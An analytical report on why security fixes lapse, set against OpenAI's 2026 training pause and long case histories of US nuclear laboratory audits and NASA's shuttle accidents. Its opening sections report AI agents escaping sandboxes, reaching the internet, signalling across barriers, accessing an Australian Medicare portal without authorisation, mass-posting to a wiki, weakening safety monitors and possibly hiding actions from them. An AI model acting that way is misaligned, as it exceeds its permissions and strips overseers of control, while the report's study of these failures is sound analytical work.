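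During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the results from the company's 23 October statement. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

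This statement is partly a progress report on the August plan. OpenAI had promised attack exercises by its own models, and it had now carried out at least one serious round of them. The round also found weaknesses that cast doubt on the other promises. Unless all of these weaknesses appeared in September, some already existed on 28 August, when OpenAI judged its environments ready for the largest run. The company added that its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without the monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, or routes that the monitors would detect but nobody would close in time.

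Attack exercises are a much better check than ticking off a list, but OpenAI was still checking itself. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published results from a pilot review earlier in the year, which had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. In November the company agreed to let outside assessors work within it, which could lead to independent verification of its fixes.

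### Old incidents that came out late

OpenAI also disclosed other incidents in the late summer and autumn, but many predated the August plan. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October and that most dated from May or June. Those earlier incidents are not evidence that fixes from July or August failed, though they can show how large the original problem was.

The most serious of these cases abroad involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal and opened public and private files. Australian authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

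The intrusion came before any of the fixes, so it does not show that a fix lapsed or failed. The plan in OpenAI's August report included clearer decisions about notifying affected parties, but its delay in telling Australia suggests that the new process was not yet working. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its agents' suspected role on the day it found the evidence, but it took 30 days to tell Australia. When it published the August report, it had known about the portal for 15 days but did not mention it.

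Outsiders revealed another incident in early September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules within weeks for reporting such behaviour. The admission makes it harder to judge whether fixes last, because a record that depends on voluntary disclosure can look clean even when incidents have occurred.

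OpenAI's own fixes could not cover some cases. OpenAI disclosed in August that its models had reached the public internet during tests at Irregular, a security company, because somebody there had misconfigured an environment meant to be closed.

The number of outside organisations notified about unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents has kept growing. Mediafax reported dozens in September, and by 23 October OpenAI had notified more than 100. The number rose because past records are still being reviewed, so the increase is poor evidence that the agents' behaviour was getting worse.

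Two later cases do look like a new problem. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had described two recent incidents in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. The July and August repairs mostly dealt with agents escaping closed environments, and they relied on the monitors to flag escapes.

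## Closing a finding without solving the problem: the US nuclear weapons laboratories

When OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's word that the latest repairs worked. The laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have a much longer public record. Government auditors repeatedly returned to them and found that a finding had been closed while the weakness remained.

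The three US nuclear weapons laboratories are Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The Department of Energy owns them and pays contractors to run them. The University of California was the contractor at Los Alamos and Livermore for decades. Since 2000, a separately organised agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has overseen all three. Most of the audits come from GAO, which examines federal agencies for Congress.

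### Nearly 50 recommendations in 20 years

Early in 1999, the Department of Energy disclosed evidence that China had obtained information on the most advanced US nuclear warhead. That April, Rezendes (1999), in *Department of Energy*, told a House subcommittee that the department's security problems had a long history. Over nearly 20 years, the General Accounting Office (GAO) had made nearly 50 recommendations on security at the department's facilities, in about 30 reports and testimonies. The department often agreed to act, but its fixes often failed and the problems returned.

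Foreign visitors were one of these problems. In 1988 GAO reported that the laboratories had run the required background checks on fewer than 10% of visitors from countries the department considered sensitive. The department responded by requiring more checks and opening a counterintelligence office at its headquarters. Six years later it exempted Los Alamos and Sandia from the new requirement, and they then carried out few checks. In 1997 GAO found that two facilities were checking only 5% of visitors from sensitive countries, and less than 2% of those from China. Meanwhile, yearly visitors from sensitive countries had grown from about 500 to over 1,800.

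After the 1988 report, the department also brought in FBI staff to help its facilities guard against spies. The FBI withdrew them in the early 1990s because people in the department resisted measures the FBI thought necessary. The withdrawal was a relapse because the staff had already been in place, while the resisted measures were a case of non-delivery. By 1996 Los Alamos was paying for the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff to watch for spies among thousands of visitors and on more than 1,000 trips abroad by its scientists. In 1999 the department brought the FBI back to direct its counterintelligence programme.

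A third problem went uncorrected for about a decade. The department's inspectors reported in 1988, 1992 and 1994 that Los Alamos had not properly separated its classified computers from its unclassified ones. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000), by a team under a former CIA counterintelligence chief, describes the 1994 finding that neither technology nor policy stopped anyone from moving classified data to an unclassified computer. The inspectors reported this to the responsible offices and to Congress, but nobody acted to fix the problem. Los Alamos partly corrected it in 1997, but classified information turned up on its unclassified network the following year. This was non-delivery because the laboratory never completed the separation.

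Auditors sometimes returned to find that things had got worse. In 1990 Livermore could not locate about 16% of its government equipment, including computers. A year later, according to Rezendes, it had found only about 3% of what was missing, and its controls over equipment were weaker than before. The department also built a new system for tracking nuclear material sent abroad, without following GAO's advice on how to make it work and without planning any acceptance tests. Three months after the system began operating, the technical committee overseeing it concluded that it would probably fail and that nobody should use it.

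Rezendes thought the main cause was a lack of accountability for contractors and the officials who supervised them. At Los Alamos and Livermore, security counted for only about 5% of the university's performance evaluation.

### From finding to closure

The department's procedure for correcting findings required a contractor to analyse the risk, the root cause, and the costs and benefits before making a repair. The contractor then verified the result, and one of the department's field offices checked it again.

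GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1992) followed 20 findings through this procedure at four weapons sites, including Livermore but not Los Alamos. For 19 of them, the contractors could not show that they had done the three required analyses. Some of them argued that a formal risk assessment could take longer than the repair, which is a reasonable objection when the repair is adding a label or a missing signature. But they had not recorded why they skipped the analyses.

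Verification was better, as GAO judged it inadequate in only two cases. One was at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, where inspectors found in 1989 that staff could get restricted documents from the technical library without needing them for their work. A new procedure required the librarian to phone the supervisor of anyone who asked for a restricted document. Contractor officials verified the fix by reading and approving the procedure, but they never tested it by sending someone to the library to ask for a document. In 1991 inspectors found the same weakness again. Without a test from 1989, nobody can say whether the fix never took effect or worked at first and later lapsed.

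The government's own checks could be just as weak. At another point Pantex had to stop staff from sharing passwords, and the department's local office had nobody with the computer knowledge to check the fix. It sent a general engineer, who examined the paperwork and listened to the contractor's explanation but did not try the program. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the field office checked only some fixes, and officials blamed a shortage of staff. But they estimated that two full-time people with the right expertise could have checked every fix. The site had more than 1,100 findings in three years, so checking the fixes would have taken little work compared with making them.

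GAO's auditors hand-picked the 20 cases, so the proportions may not hold for the more than 2,100 findings the department recorded at its weapons-related facilities between January 1989 and September 1990.

### The audit of 2000

Eight years later, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2000) used the same approach to review 15 findings at Los Alamos and 13 at Livermore, again picked by hand. Los Alamos had not done a formal risk assessment or a cost-benefit analysis for any of its 15 findings, and five had no root cause analysis. Livermore had generally done all three or explained why it had not.

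Los Alamos officials said that they assessed risks informally as soon as they learned of problems, and that most of the findings concerned rules they had to follow whatever the cost. They had required a written root cause analysis for every finding since 1998, and after GAO's review they also required formal risk assessments. The missing paperwork may have done little harm. Four of the findings without a root cause analysis dated from before the 1998 requirement, and later inspections did not report those problems again. These cases show that a fix can last without the analysis, but four are too few to show that the analysis was unnecessary.

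In 1999 inspectors at Livermore made a finding that seemed to call for new doors on vaults holding nuclear material. Livermore concluded from an analysis that the doors would cost about $200,000 and their installation another $1 million, for little extra security, so it asked the department for permission to keep the old ones. This was also a request for an exemption, but the analysis provided a written argument that somebody else could examine.

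GAO's more serious criticism concerned the department's independent inspectors, who worked from headquarters and were separate from the offices that managed the laboratories. The inspectors did not have to verify that a laboratory had fixed the problems they found, and they had no formal part in closing findings, which the regional offices did. From 1995 to 1998, the inspectors' findings did not even go into the department's central tracking system, partly because the inspection reports did not number or highlight the findings.

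The inspectors believed that their 1998 report on the Livermore laboratory contained eight findings, but Livermore's staff identified only six. The staff never wrote plans for the other two, which concerned the guard force and personnel security, and nobody ever closed them. The staff also mistook a passage about nuclear material inventories for a finding, so they corrected and closed a problem that the inspectors had not raised.

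The department replied that the managers responsible for the laboratory should close findings, as is common in government and industry, and that inspectors should follow up when a weakness was serious enough. GAO agreed that managers should be responsible for the repair. But two or three years could pass between inspections, and GAO argued that the people who had made a finding could best judge whether the repair had dealt with it. The Livermore mix-up supports GAO's argument, because the inspectors would have noticed at once that two of their findings were missing. In 1999 the inspectors started numbering their findings, helping with the plans and making follow-up visits, but the regional offices still closed the findings.

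### Marginal and excellent in the same year

Officials who wanted to know whether Los Alamos was secure could consult four different ratings. The table shows GAO's compilation of them.

| Year | Independent inspectors | Regional office's survey | Contract performance | Report to the President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | No overall rating | Marginal | Exceeds expectations | Marginal |
| 1995 | No inspection | Satisfactory | Far exceeds expectations | Satisfactory |
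| 1996 | No inspection | No survey | Far exceeds expectations | Satisfactory |
| 1997 | No rating | Marginal | Meets expectations | No report |
| 1998 | No overall rating | Marginal | Excellent | Marginal |
| 1999 | Satisfactory | Marginal | Pending | Pending |

Some of the differences have innocent explanations. In 1999 the regional office did its survey in May, and the inspectors who came in August noted improvements since May. Livermore's ratings for 1996 ranged from "marginal" to "far exceeds expectations", but the "marginal" rating covered only the laboratory's special response team.

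The contract ratings are harder to excuse. The department negotiated the criteria with the contractor, and they included the percentage of corrective action plans completed on time and the number of self-assessments completed. A laboratory could score well by closing findings quickly, whether or not the fixes worked. Los Alamos got its "excellent" in 1998, although Rezendes noted that it had reported 45 compromises of classified matter and other infractions that year, up from an average of 20 a year over the previous three. For 2000 the department based 75% of the contract rating for Los Alamos and Livermore on inspections and surveys, but the other 25% still depended on producing corrective action plans on time.

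The department's progress reports had a similar weakness. The Redmond panel, which visited the laboratories around the same time, found that the department called a directive "implemented" once it had been issued. In September 1999 the department claimed to have implemented a recommendation that the laboratories' counterintelligence offices contact all employees who had met foreign nationals from sensitive countries. The panel found that the offices knew about the recommendation but had not yet carried it out. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's report credits the department with a "good but inconsistent start" and praises its new programme of yearly counterintelligence inspections. But according to Nextgov's *Report slams DOE counterintelligence*, the panel dismissed as "nonsense" statements from headquarters that all was now well.

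### Los Alamos from 1999 to 2007

Los Alamos then had a series of incidents, most involving classified information on small portable devices. GAO reported that in 1999 a scientist moved classified information onto unmarked disks and took them out of authorised work areas.

In 2000, a US nuclear weapons laboratory lost track of two hard drives that held nuclear weapon design information for the emergency team that disables nuclear devices. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) reports that the laboratory's director learned on 1 June that nobody had been able to account for the drives for at least 24 days. Searchers found them on 16 June behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside the vault where they belonged.

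A panel chaired by former senator Warren Rudman had reported on the laboratories' security a year earlier. Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) gives Rudman's view that the new lapse showed how little of the panel's advice the department had followed. On that view, the lapse was a case of non-delivery. But Baker and Hamilton, who reviewed the incident at the request of the president and the energy secretary, could not establish how or why the drives had disappeared, so it is hard to say which of the missing measures, if any, would have kept them in the vault.

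On several occasions in 2003 and 2004, the laboratory again could not account for classified disks and drives. In 2004 its director shut down operations, partly because of the security problems. Some work stopped for as long as 10 months, and the shutdown may have cost up to $370 million. *Nuclear Security* (Aloise, Barkakati and Wilshusen, 2008) reports that the laboratory identified over 3,400 safety and security deficiencies to correct during the shutdown. Work had fully resumed by May 2005.

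The department also opened the contract to run Los Alamos to competition for the first time. A consortium of the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms won the contract and took over in June 2006, so the university, which had been the previous contractor, stayed on as a partner.

Four months later, police found classified material from Los Alamos during a drug raid on a private home. An employee of a subcontractor had copied classified information to a USB stick and taken it out of the laboratory, along with many classified documents. This was about 17 months after the laboratory had fully reopened.

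Aloise and colleagues treat the episode as a failure to sustain improvements, which would make it a relapse, and they point to how quickly performance declined after the reopening. Other evidence points to repairs that were too narrow or never complete. NNSA's security office noted in 2007 that the laboratory had changed its procedures and bought new equipment after each incident. Security had steadily improved as a result, but the laboratory had not dealt with the underlying causes, so incidents of the same kind continued, which makes this a case of recurrence. The 2006 incident was also a case of non-delivery, because in its own analysis, the laboratory blamed it on inconsistent use of the department's policy for building security into everyday work, which had been in force since at least 2001.

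Each of the three descriptions is probably right about different controls. The laboratory accepted that some fixes had lapsed, because its list of the critical issues behind the incident included a failure in some cases to sustain corrective actions. The public audits do not give a test history for each control, and without one nobody can say how many of the roughly 3,400 deficiencies from the shutdown had stayed fixed.

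In July 2007 the secretary of energy issued a compliance order, which legally required the new contractor to carry out 14 specific actions by December 2008. Each violation could cost the contractor up to $100,000 per day.

### Why the 2008 audit doubted that the gains would last

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), published in June, lists measurable improvements at the laboratory. Los Alamos had cut the number of classified disks and drives it had to track individually from 87,000 to about 4,300. It had moved its most sensitive nuclear material from nine areas into one, destroyed about 30,000 classified weapon parts, and reduced its vault-type rooms from 142 to 111. It was also removing the functions that let classified computers write to new disks.

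Changes like these have a better chance of lasting than a rule about how to handle disks, because nobody has to look after a disk that no longer exists, and a computer that can't write disks stays that way until somebody changes it. Some of the other reductions did less for security. Los Alamos closed 77 facilities in fiscal year 2007, but only two contained anything classified. One of these had six vault-type rooms, and the building that replaced it had 11.

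Several old findings were still open in substance. The department's independent inspectors had criticised the storage of classified weapon parts in 2003, 2007 and 2008. The laboratory told GAO that it would eliminate all 24 of its non-standard storage areas by August 2008, but it planned to keep four and to remove another only in 2009. Reviewers had raised concerns about the system for tracking nuclear material in five years since 2002. The system was more than 20 years old, and a $3 million replacement was due in 2010. Both were cases of non-delivery. The inspectors also found that some of the laboratory's corrective action plans still had inadequate root cause analyses, eight years after GAO had criticised the laboratory for leaving them out.

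Los Alamos officials named three things that would keep the improvements going, and GAO found a weakness in each. The first was the compliance order. Most of the actions in the laboratory's plan were one-time steps, such as documenting that managers had met their staff to discuss security, placing reprimands in personnel files, or revising the policy on escorting visitors. The laboratory could complete all of them by December 2008, and after that the department could no longer impose the order's daily penalties, so the order gave the contractor a strong reason to finish the plan but no reason to keep the fixes working afterwards.

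The second was a new management system, required by the contract, to measure the laboratory's performance and warn managers of problems. In 2008 it recorded whether the laboratory met its main milestones, but it did not yet include the measures of everyday work that might show a control beginning to fail. An NNSA official thought the system might need another three to four years, so it would not be ready when the order ran out.

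The third was money. Each year NNSA decided how much of a performance fee the contractor had earned. The contractor could earn up to $51.3 million for fiscal year 2008, of which $1.43 million depended on objective measures of security. Nearly all of that $1.43 million rewarded compliance with existing requirements, such as publishing policies and maintaining equipment on schedule. Only $30,000 was for long-term improvement, and the contractor could earn it by writing a modernisation plan. NNSA had given the laboratory no guidance on what to include.

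In fiscal year 2007, when the USB stick was discovered, the contractor still earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million available for objective security measures. But NNSA also judged the contractor's leadership more broadly, and because of the incident it withheld 65% of a fee of just over $10 million, which cost the contractor more than $6 million. NNSA could punish a visible disaster, but the contractor stood to gain almost nothing from making one less likely over the long term.

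NNSA's local office was short of security staff, so it could not easily make up for this by checking the laboratory more often. In October 2007 it had 13 security staff, which it said was enough to cover 15% of the laboratory's facilities, and the number then fell.

In its comments, NNSA pointed to the progress on parts, documents and vaults, and said that other weapons sites also had trouble with storage and their management systems. GAO acknowledged the progress but doubted that it would continue.

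### Livermore's guards

The clearest relapse in these audits happened at Livermore, the laboratory that had done its paperwork properly in 2000. In 1999, independent inspectors found significant weaknesses in how it protected its most sensitive nuclear material from terrorist attack. Livermore began a major programme of improvements and, according to the inspectors, had dealt with most of the problems by 2002. Aloise and colleagues report that the better performance seems to have lasted through December 2006, when the guards did well in an exercise.

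In April 2008 the inspectors staged a mock terrorist attack on Livermore and gave it the lowest possible ratings for its guards' performance and its physical protection of classified material. Since the previous exercise, the laboratory had not held a full test of its guard force or tested equipment essential to its defence plan under working conditions. Livermore and NNSA officials acknowledged that the lack of thorough testing had contributed significantly to the poor result.

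Unlike in most of the Los Alamos episodes, a good test result came before the bad one here, so the fix had been delivered. It lasted for several years and then failed within 16 months. GAO called its observations preliminary, but the sequence of test results is hard to explain unless the fix worked and later failed.

Outsiders would not have learned this from the yearly survey, in which NNSA's local office had given Livermore the highest possible security rating six months before the mock attack. The inspectors found that the survey had not been comprehensive and that its ratings did not match what the surveyors had observed.

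### A completed order and a weak network

In January 2009, NNSA's local office confirmed that Los Alamos had completed every action in the compliance order on time. GAO was then auditing the laboratory's classified computer network, which had about 3,800 users. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) reports significant weaknesses in passwords, access rights, encryption, monitoring and software maintenance. The details are in a separate classified report.

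The order had required Los Alamos to reaccredit all its classified computer systems by assessing each one's risks and formally approving it again. The laboratory did so. GAO then examined five systems that were critical to the laboratory's weapons work. The risk assessment for one did not follow the latest method. According to the security plans for the other four, the laboratory had not evaluated all known threats and vulnerabilities. GAO's testers also found numerous weaknesses that the laboratory's tests had missed. Those tests had found 104 weaknesses in the five systems, but the laboratory had not yet written plans to correct them.

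The earlier repairs had made the network more important. Every high-profile incident had involved portable disks or drives, so Los Alamos had moved more and more information from these devices to the network, which was part of how it reduced the problem of missing disks. But it did not mark the classification of individual documents on the network or keep an inventory of them, so it did not know how many classified documents were there or what types they were.

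NNSA generally agreed with the recommendations but thought the laboratory deserved more credit. Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* quotes a written reply from Michael Kane, a senior NNSA official. Kane accepted that people had questioned the laboratory's ability to sustain improvements, but said too little time had passed since the order to tell whether it had solved the problem. At NNSA's request, GAO added a recommendation to assess this 12 months after the laboratory completed the order.

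Kane's objection was sound about relapse, because nobody can measure within a few months whether a fix lasts. It was a weaker answer to the audit as a whole. Most of what GAO described was work that had not been completed: risk assessments that left out known threats, contingency plans that nobody had tested, and a central security office with no authority to make the laboratory's divisions follow its rules. The auditors could see these gaps without waiting a year.

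Part of the dispute was about money. For fiscal year 2008, Los Alamos had asked for $27 million for computer security and received $18 million. The laboratory said the shortfall limited its ability to install security updates and keep an inventory, while NNSA said the request exceeded the money it had available. The local office had two full-time staff to oversee the laboratory's computer security. NNSA officials thought it needed four, but the office's manager disagreed.

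### How GAO closed its own recommendations

GAO eventually closed every recommendation from its 2008 audit as "implemented". GAO's follow-up page for *Los Alamos National Laboratory* gives the reasons. The laboratory had issued a strategic security plan in September 2008 that covered all the old problems, with targets and schedules up to fiscal year 2014, and revised the plan every year. GAO found meaningful incentives for security in the fee plans for 2010 and 2011. NNSA had also told its sites to consider security when reducing their facilities, and repeated this instruction through fiscal year 2012.

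This is real progress on the weakness GAO had criticised most, the lack of any reason to keep improving after the order expired. GAO closed its recommendations when it saw the plan and better incentives it had asked for, but it would have taken another round of tests to show whether security itself, including the guards, vaults and networks, had improved.

GAO was more lenient in closing its recommendations from 2000. Its follow-up page for *Nuclear Security* marks all four as implemented, although part of the work on two of them remained undone and GAO had spent years criticising premature closure. One of the two was to give laboratory staff direct access to the department's database of findings, so that a site could learn from problems elsewhere. Most laboratory staff work for contractors, and according to the accompanying note, the department was still studying whether the benefits of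 giving contractors access would justify the cost. The other was to make the different security ratings more consistent. According to the note on that recommendation, there had been some improvement, but it was not clear when, or if, all contracts would link performance to security ratings.

The more recent figures from MeriTalk, which cover the whole department, also count closed recommendations and not fixes that still work.

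## Why working safeguards lapse

The performance of Livermore's guards declined during 16 months without a full test. The lack of full tests explains why the decline went unnoticed, but not why the laboratory stopped holding them. Accident researchers have proposed several answers. They mostly study crashes and explosions rather than theft, and their evidence ranges from statistics on thousands of rocket launches to the close study of a single disaster.

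### Pressure for output

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the most general mechanism in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured daily work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pushes tend to move it towards an accident without anyone deciding to take more risk, because each change is a sensible way to save time or money.

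Managers see costs every month and staff feel their workload every day, but they usually can't see the limit of safe operation until somebody crosses it. Rasmussen thought that layered defences made this worse. If a system has three safeguards and an engineer skips one, the other two still hold and nothing happens, so the saving seems to carry no risk. Another team may be skipping a different safeguard for the same reason. He expected such defences to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. A safety campaign can move work back from the limit, but only while the campaign lasts, so he preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it.

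The model is hard to refute because an investigator can find some saving that preceded almost any accident, and hardly anyone investigates the organisations that made the same savings and had no accident.

### Deviations that become normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that sealed it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces the history of those rings. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol first found one damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design had not allowed for any such damage, but they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had an adequate safety margin, and kept flying. They judged later damage against what they had already accepted,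 and within a few years it had become a normal result of a flight.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her view, NASA's engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and accepted the damage in formal, documented reviews, so an auditor looking for violations would have found few. A signed document accepting a risk may therefore itself be a step in the lapse. People often use the phrase differently, for staff who break rules and get away with it. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, summarises it roughly that way when discussing an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies the idea to AI.

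In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one. If people count a near miss as a success, it gives them no reason to restore a safeguard.

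### Practice that leaves the written rules behind

In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, found no single mistake large enough to explain it. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes units that had each adapted the common rules to their own work. The helicopter crews, for example, routinely kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone even when they were inside it, and the fighter pilots didn't know this.

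Snook calls the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". It can happen without any pressure to save money. Local habits work well while units seldom depend on each other, but they cause trouble when the units do, because each assumes the others still follow the original rules. In the invented company from earlier, the storage team might stop reviewing new program accounts because it believes the login team reviews them, while the login team checks only human accounts and believes the storage team handles the program accounts. Each team's routine would look reasonable to anyone who examined only that team.

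### Forgetting, departures and replaced systems

The psychologist James Reason described a cycle in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) in which an organisation spends heavily on protection after an accident, then several quiet years pass and the protection starts to look excessive. He added that organisations often use new protection to increase output. The Davy lamp, for example, burned without igniting the gas in coal mines, so owners sent miners into gassier seams, and explosions increased.

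Organisations can also lose knowledge when people leave, though this is not the only cause. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied American shipyards that built cargo ships of one standard design during the Second World War. It estimated that what a yard had learned from production faded by about a quarter each month, so only about 3% would remain after a year (0.75¹²). Staff turnover did not seem to explain the loss, but the yards had divided the work into simple jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. Turnover may matter more when a security control depends on one engineer who remembers why a strange firewall rule exists, because a successor may delete the rule while tidying up.

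A control can also lapse when it stays unchanged while engineers replace the system around it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson discusses this as "asynchronous evolution" in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). The standard example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Ariane 4's engineers had left one calculation unprotected against very large numbers because that rocket could never produce them. Ariane 5 flew a different path that did produce them, and it was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Its backup unit ran the same software and had failed a moment before the main one. The two-person rule that covered only the invented company's old storage system is a milder case.

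### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

A presidential commission under William Rogers investigated the loss of *Challenger* and recommended changes to both the rocket and the organisation. Eighty-seven successful shuttle missions followed before *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) examined what had happened to the earlier reforms. The last column below applies the terms used for AI developers and the weapons laboratories.

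| Change after *Challenger* | Position by 2003 | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New design for the booster joint | Still in use, and no shuttle was lost to this fault again | Durable |
| A safety office with direct authority across the agency | The office existed without that authority, and much of the safety work still depended on the programmes for money | Non-delivery |
| Control of the shuttle programme moved from Houston to headquarters | NASA moved it back to Houston in 1996 | Revision |
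| A flight rate that matched the available resources | NASA had dropped its most ambitious targets, but a space station deadline brought the schedule pressure back | Partial relapse |

The engineering repair to the joint lasted, but most of the organisational repairs didn't. Los Alamos was similar, in that the safest gains came from removing disks and vaults. The redesigned joint stayed in place without anyone having to argue for it at budget meetings, whereas a safety office needs money and authority every year. The board found that the shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade.

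The *Columbia* accident had a different physical cause. A piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and broke the front edge of the left wing. The shuttle's specifications didn't allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures, and staff had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a piece of foam hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), little investigation followed because NASA counted the flight as a success. Managers had ordered work on that foam loss, but *Columbia* took off before that work was finished.

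While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers needed the pictures to prove the danger. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position the night before the *Challenger* launch, when they advised waiting for warmer weather but could not prove that the cold would make the rings fail.

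The board traced the accident's deeper causes to the programme's history of tight budgets, changing priorities, schedule pressure, and treating an experimental vehicle as routine. It thought NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. This account includes several of the mechanisms, but it doesn't independently confirm all of them. Vaughan helped to write the chapter that compares the two accidents, so her theory shaped the investigation as well as fitting its results. The board also knew the outcome when it identified these causes. The same organisation had brought dozens of crews home with the same budgets and habits, and a single accident can't show how much each factor added to the risk.

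### How quickly organisations lose what they learned

Rocket launches allow a more systematic test because there are thousands of them and failures are hard to hide. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used them to compare learning from success with learning from failure. The data cover more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, or about one in eleven. The paper used logistic regression to estimate how various factors, including an organisation's past successes and failures, changed the odds that a launch would succeed.

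The model also discounts old experience, using a depreciation parameter for the share of past experience that still counts after a year, estimated from how later launches turned out. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after one year but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If the same rates continued, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone after about six years, and half the knowledge from a success after less than eight months. After 17 years, the time between the two shuttle accidents, about 14% of the knowledge from a failure would remain (0.89¹⁷).

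That 14% is an illustration, not a measurement of how much knowledge NASA retained. In this study, "knowledge" means an effect on later launch results. The researchers did not interview the engineers of 1957 or track whether individual repairs stayed in place. A programme could lose an old safeguard and still improve because it had bought a better engine. Some programmes may also have closed after bad failures, which would leave the better learners in the data. The researchers found little significant learning from success, but the University of Colorado Denver reports that they did not rule it out in other settings.

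Near misses are more relevant to a company that hopes never to have a catastrophe. strategy+business reports that organisations learned poorly from them and from small failures, and that scapegoating the people responsible may hamper improvement. If an organisation dismisses someone for a mistake, it may lose the employee who best understands what went wrong.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found that pharmaceutical companies alternated between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals, such as developing new drugs. After a serious error, a company focused more on safety, and further errors became less likely. As time passed, its focus shifted back to other goals and the risk rose again, until another serious error restarted the cycle.

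The Energy Department suggests reviewing a fix at six months, when the people involved probably still remember the incident well. A good result then is little evidence that the fix will still work in the fourth year. But the drug study, too, tracked errors across whole companies rather than particular safeguards, so a company can't use it to predict which of its controls will lapse first or when.

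### When someone is looking for the gap

Foam hits a space shuttle's wing by accident, but an attacker can choose the weakest control and wait until it fails, so past accident rates are a poor guide to security. A gap may have caused no harm for five years only because nobody capable was looking for it, and a new attacker or a more capable model can suddenly make it dangerous.

The larger problem is that a company may never notice the theft of its model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A rocket explosion, by contrast, is obvious. Suppose a lapsed control lets in one thief every ten years on average, and the company detects one theft in five. It would then wait an average of 50 years for the first theft it could learn from. Until then, its records would show no harm from letting the control lapse. The studies of rockets and drug makers measured learning from recorded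 failures, so they probably overstate how much a company would learn from thefts.

Security has one advantage, which is that a company can attack itself cheaply and often. The *Columbia* investigators ran a convincing test in July 2003, when they fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across, but this was five months after the accident. A developer can send a tester, or a team of AI agents, against its own network every night. OpenAI's technical report on the July breach recommends this because establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. Such testing reveals Rasmussen's otherwise invisible limit, provided that nobody cuts the testing budget and the testers look in the right places.

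The mechanisms probably apply to security too, because they concern how people respond to pressure and to a lack of bad news, and a silent lapse produces even less bad news than a silent hazard. The numbers don't transfer, so the 89% figure shouldn't be used in security forecasts.

### What there is direct evidence of at AI developers

Almost all the direct evidence comes from OpenAI, and other developers may have the same problems or fewer.

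The best-supported mechanism is that systems change while their controls stay the same. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and that this left out the July evaluations. It also says that the network controls in its test environment reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The models being tested there had since become able to find previously unknown flaws. The controls had not lapsed in the ordinary sense, since many of them still worked as intended, but they were designed with weaker models in mind. The technical report's warning that unrelated changes can open gaps is a general lesson, and OpenAI doesn't trace the July breach to such a change.

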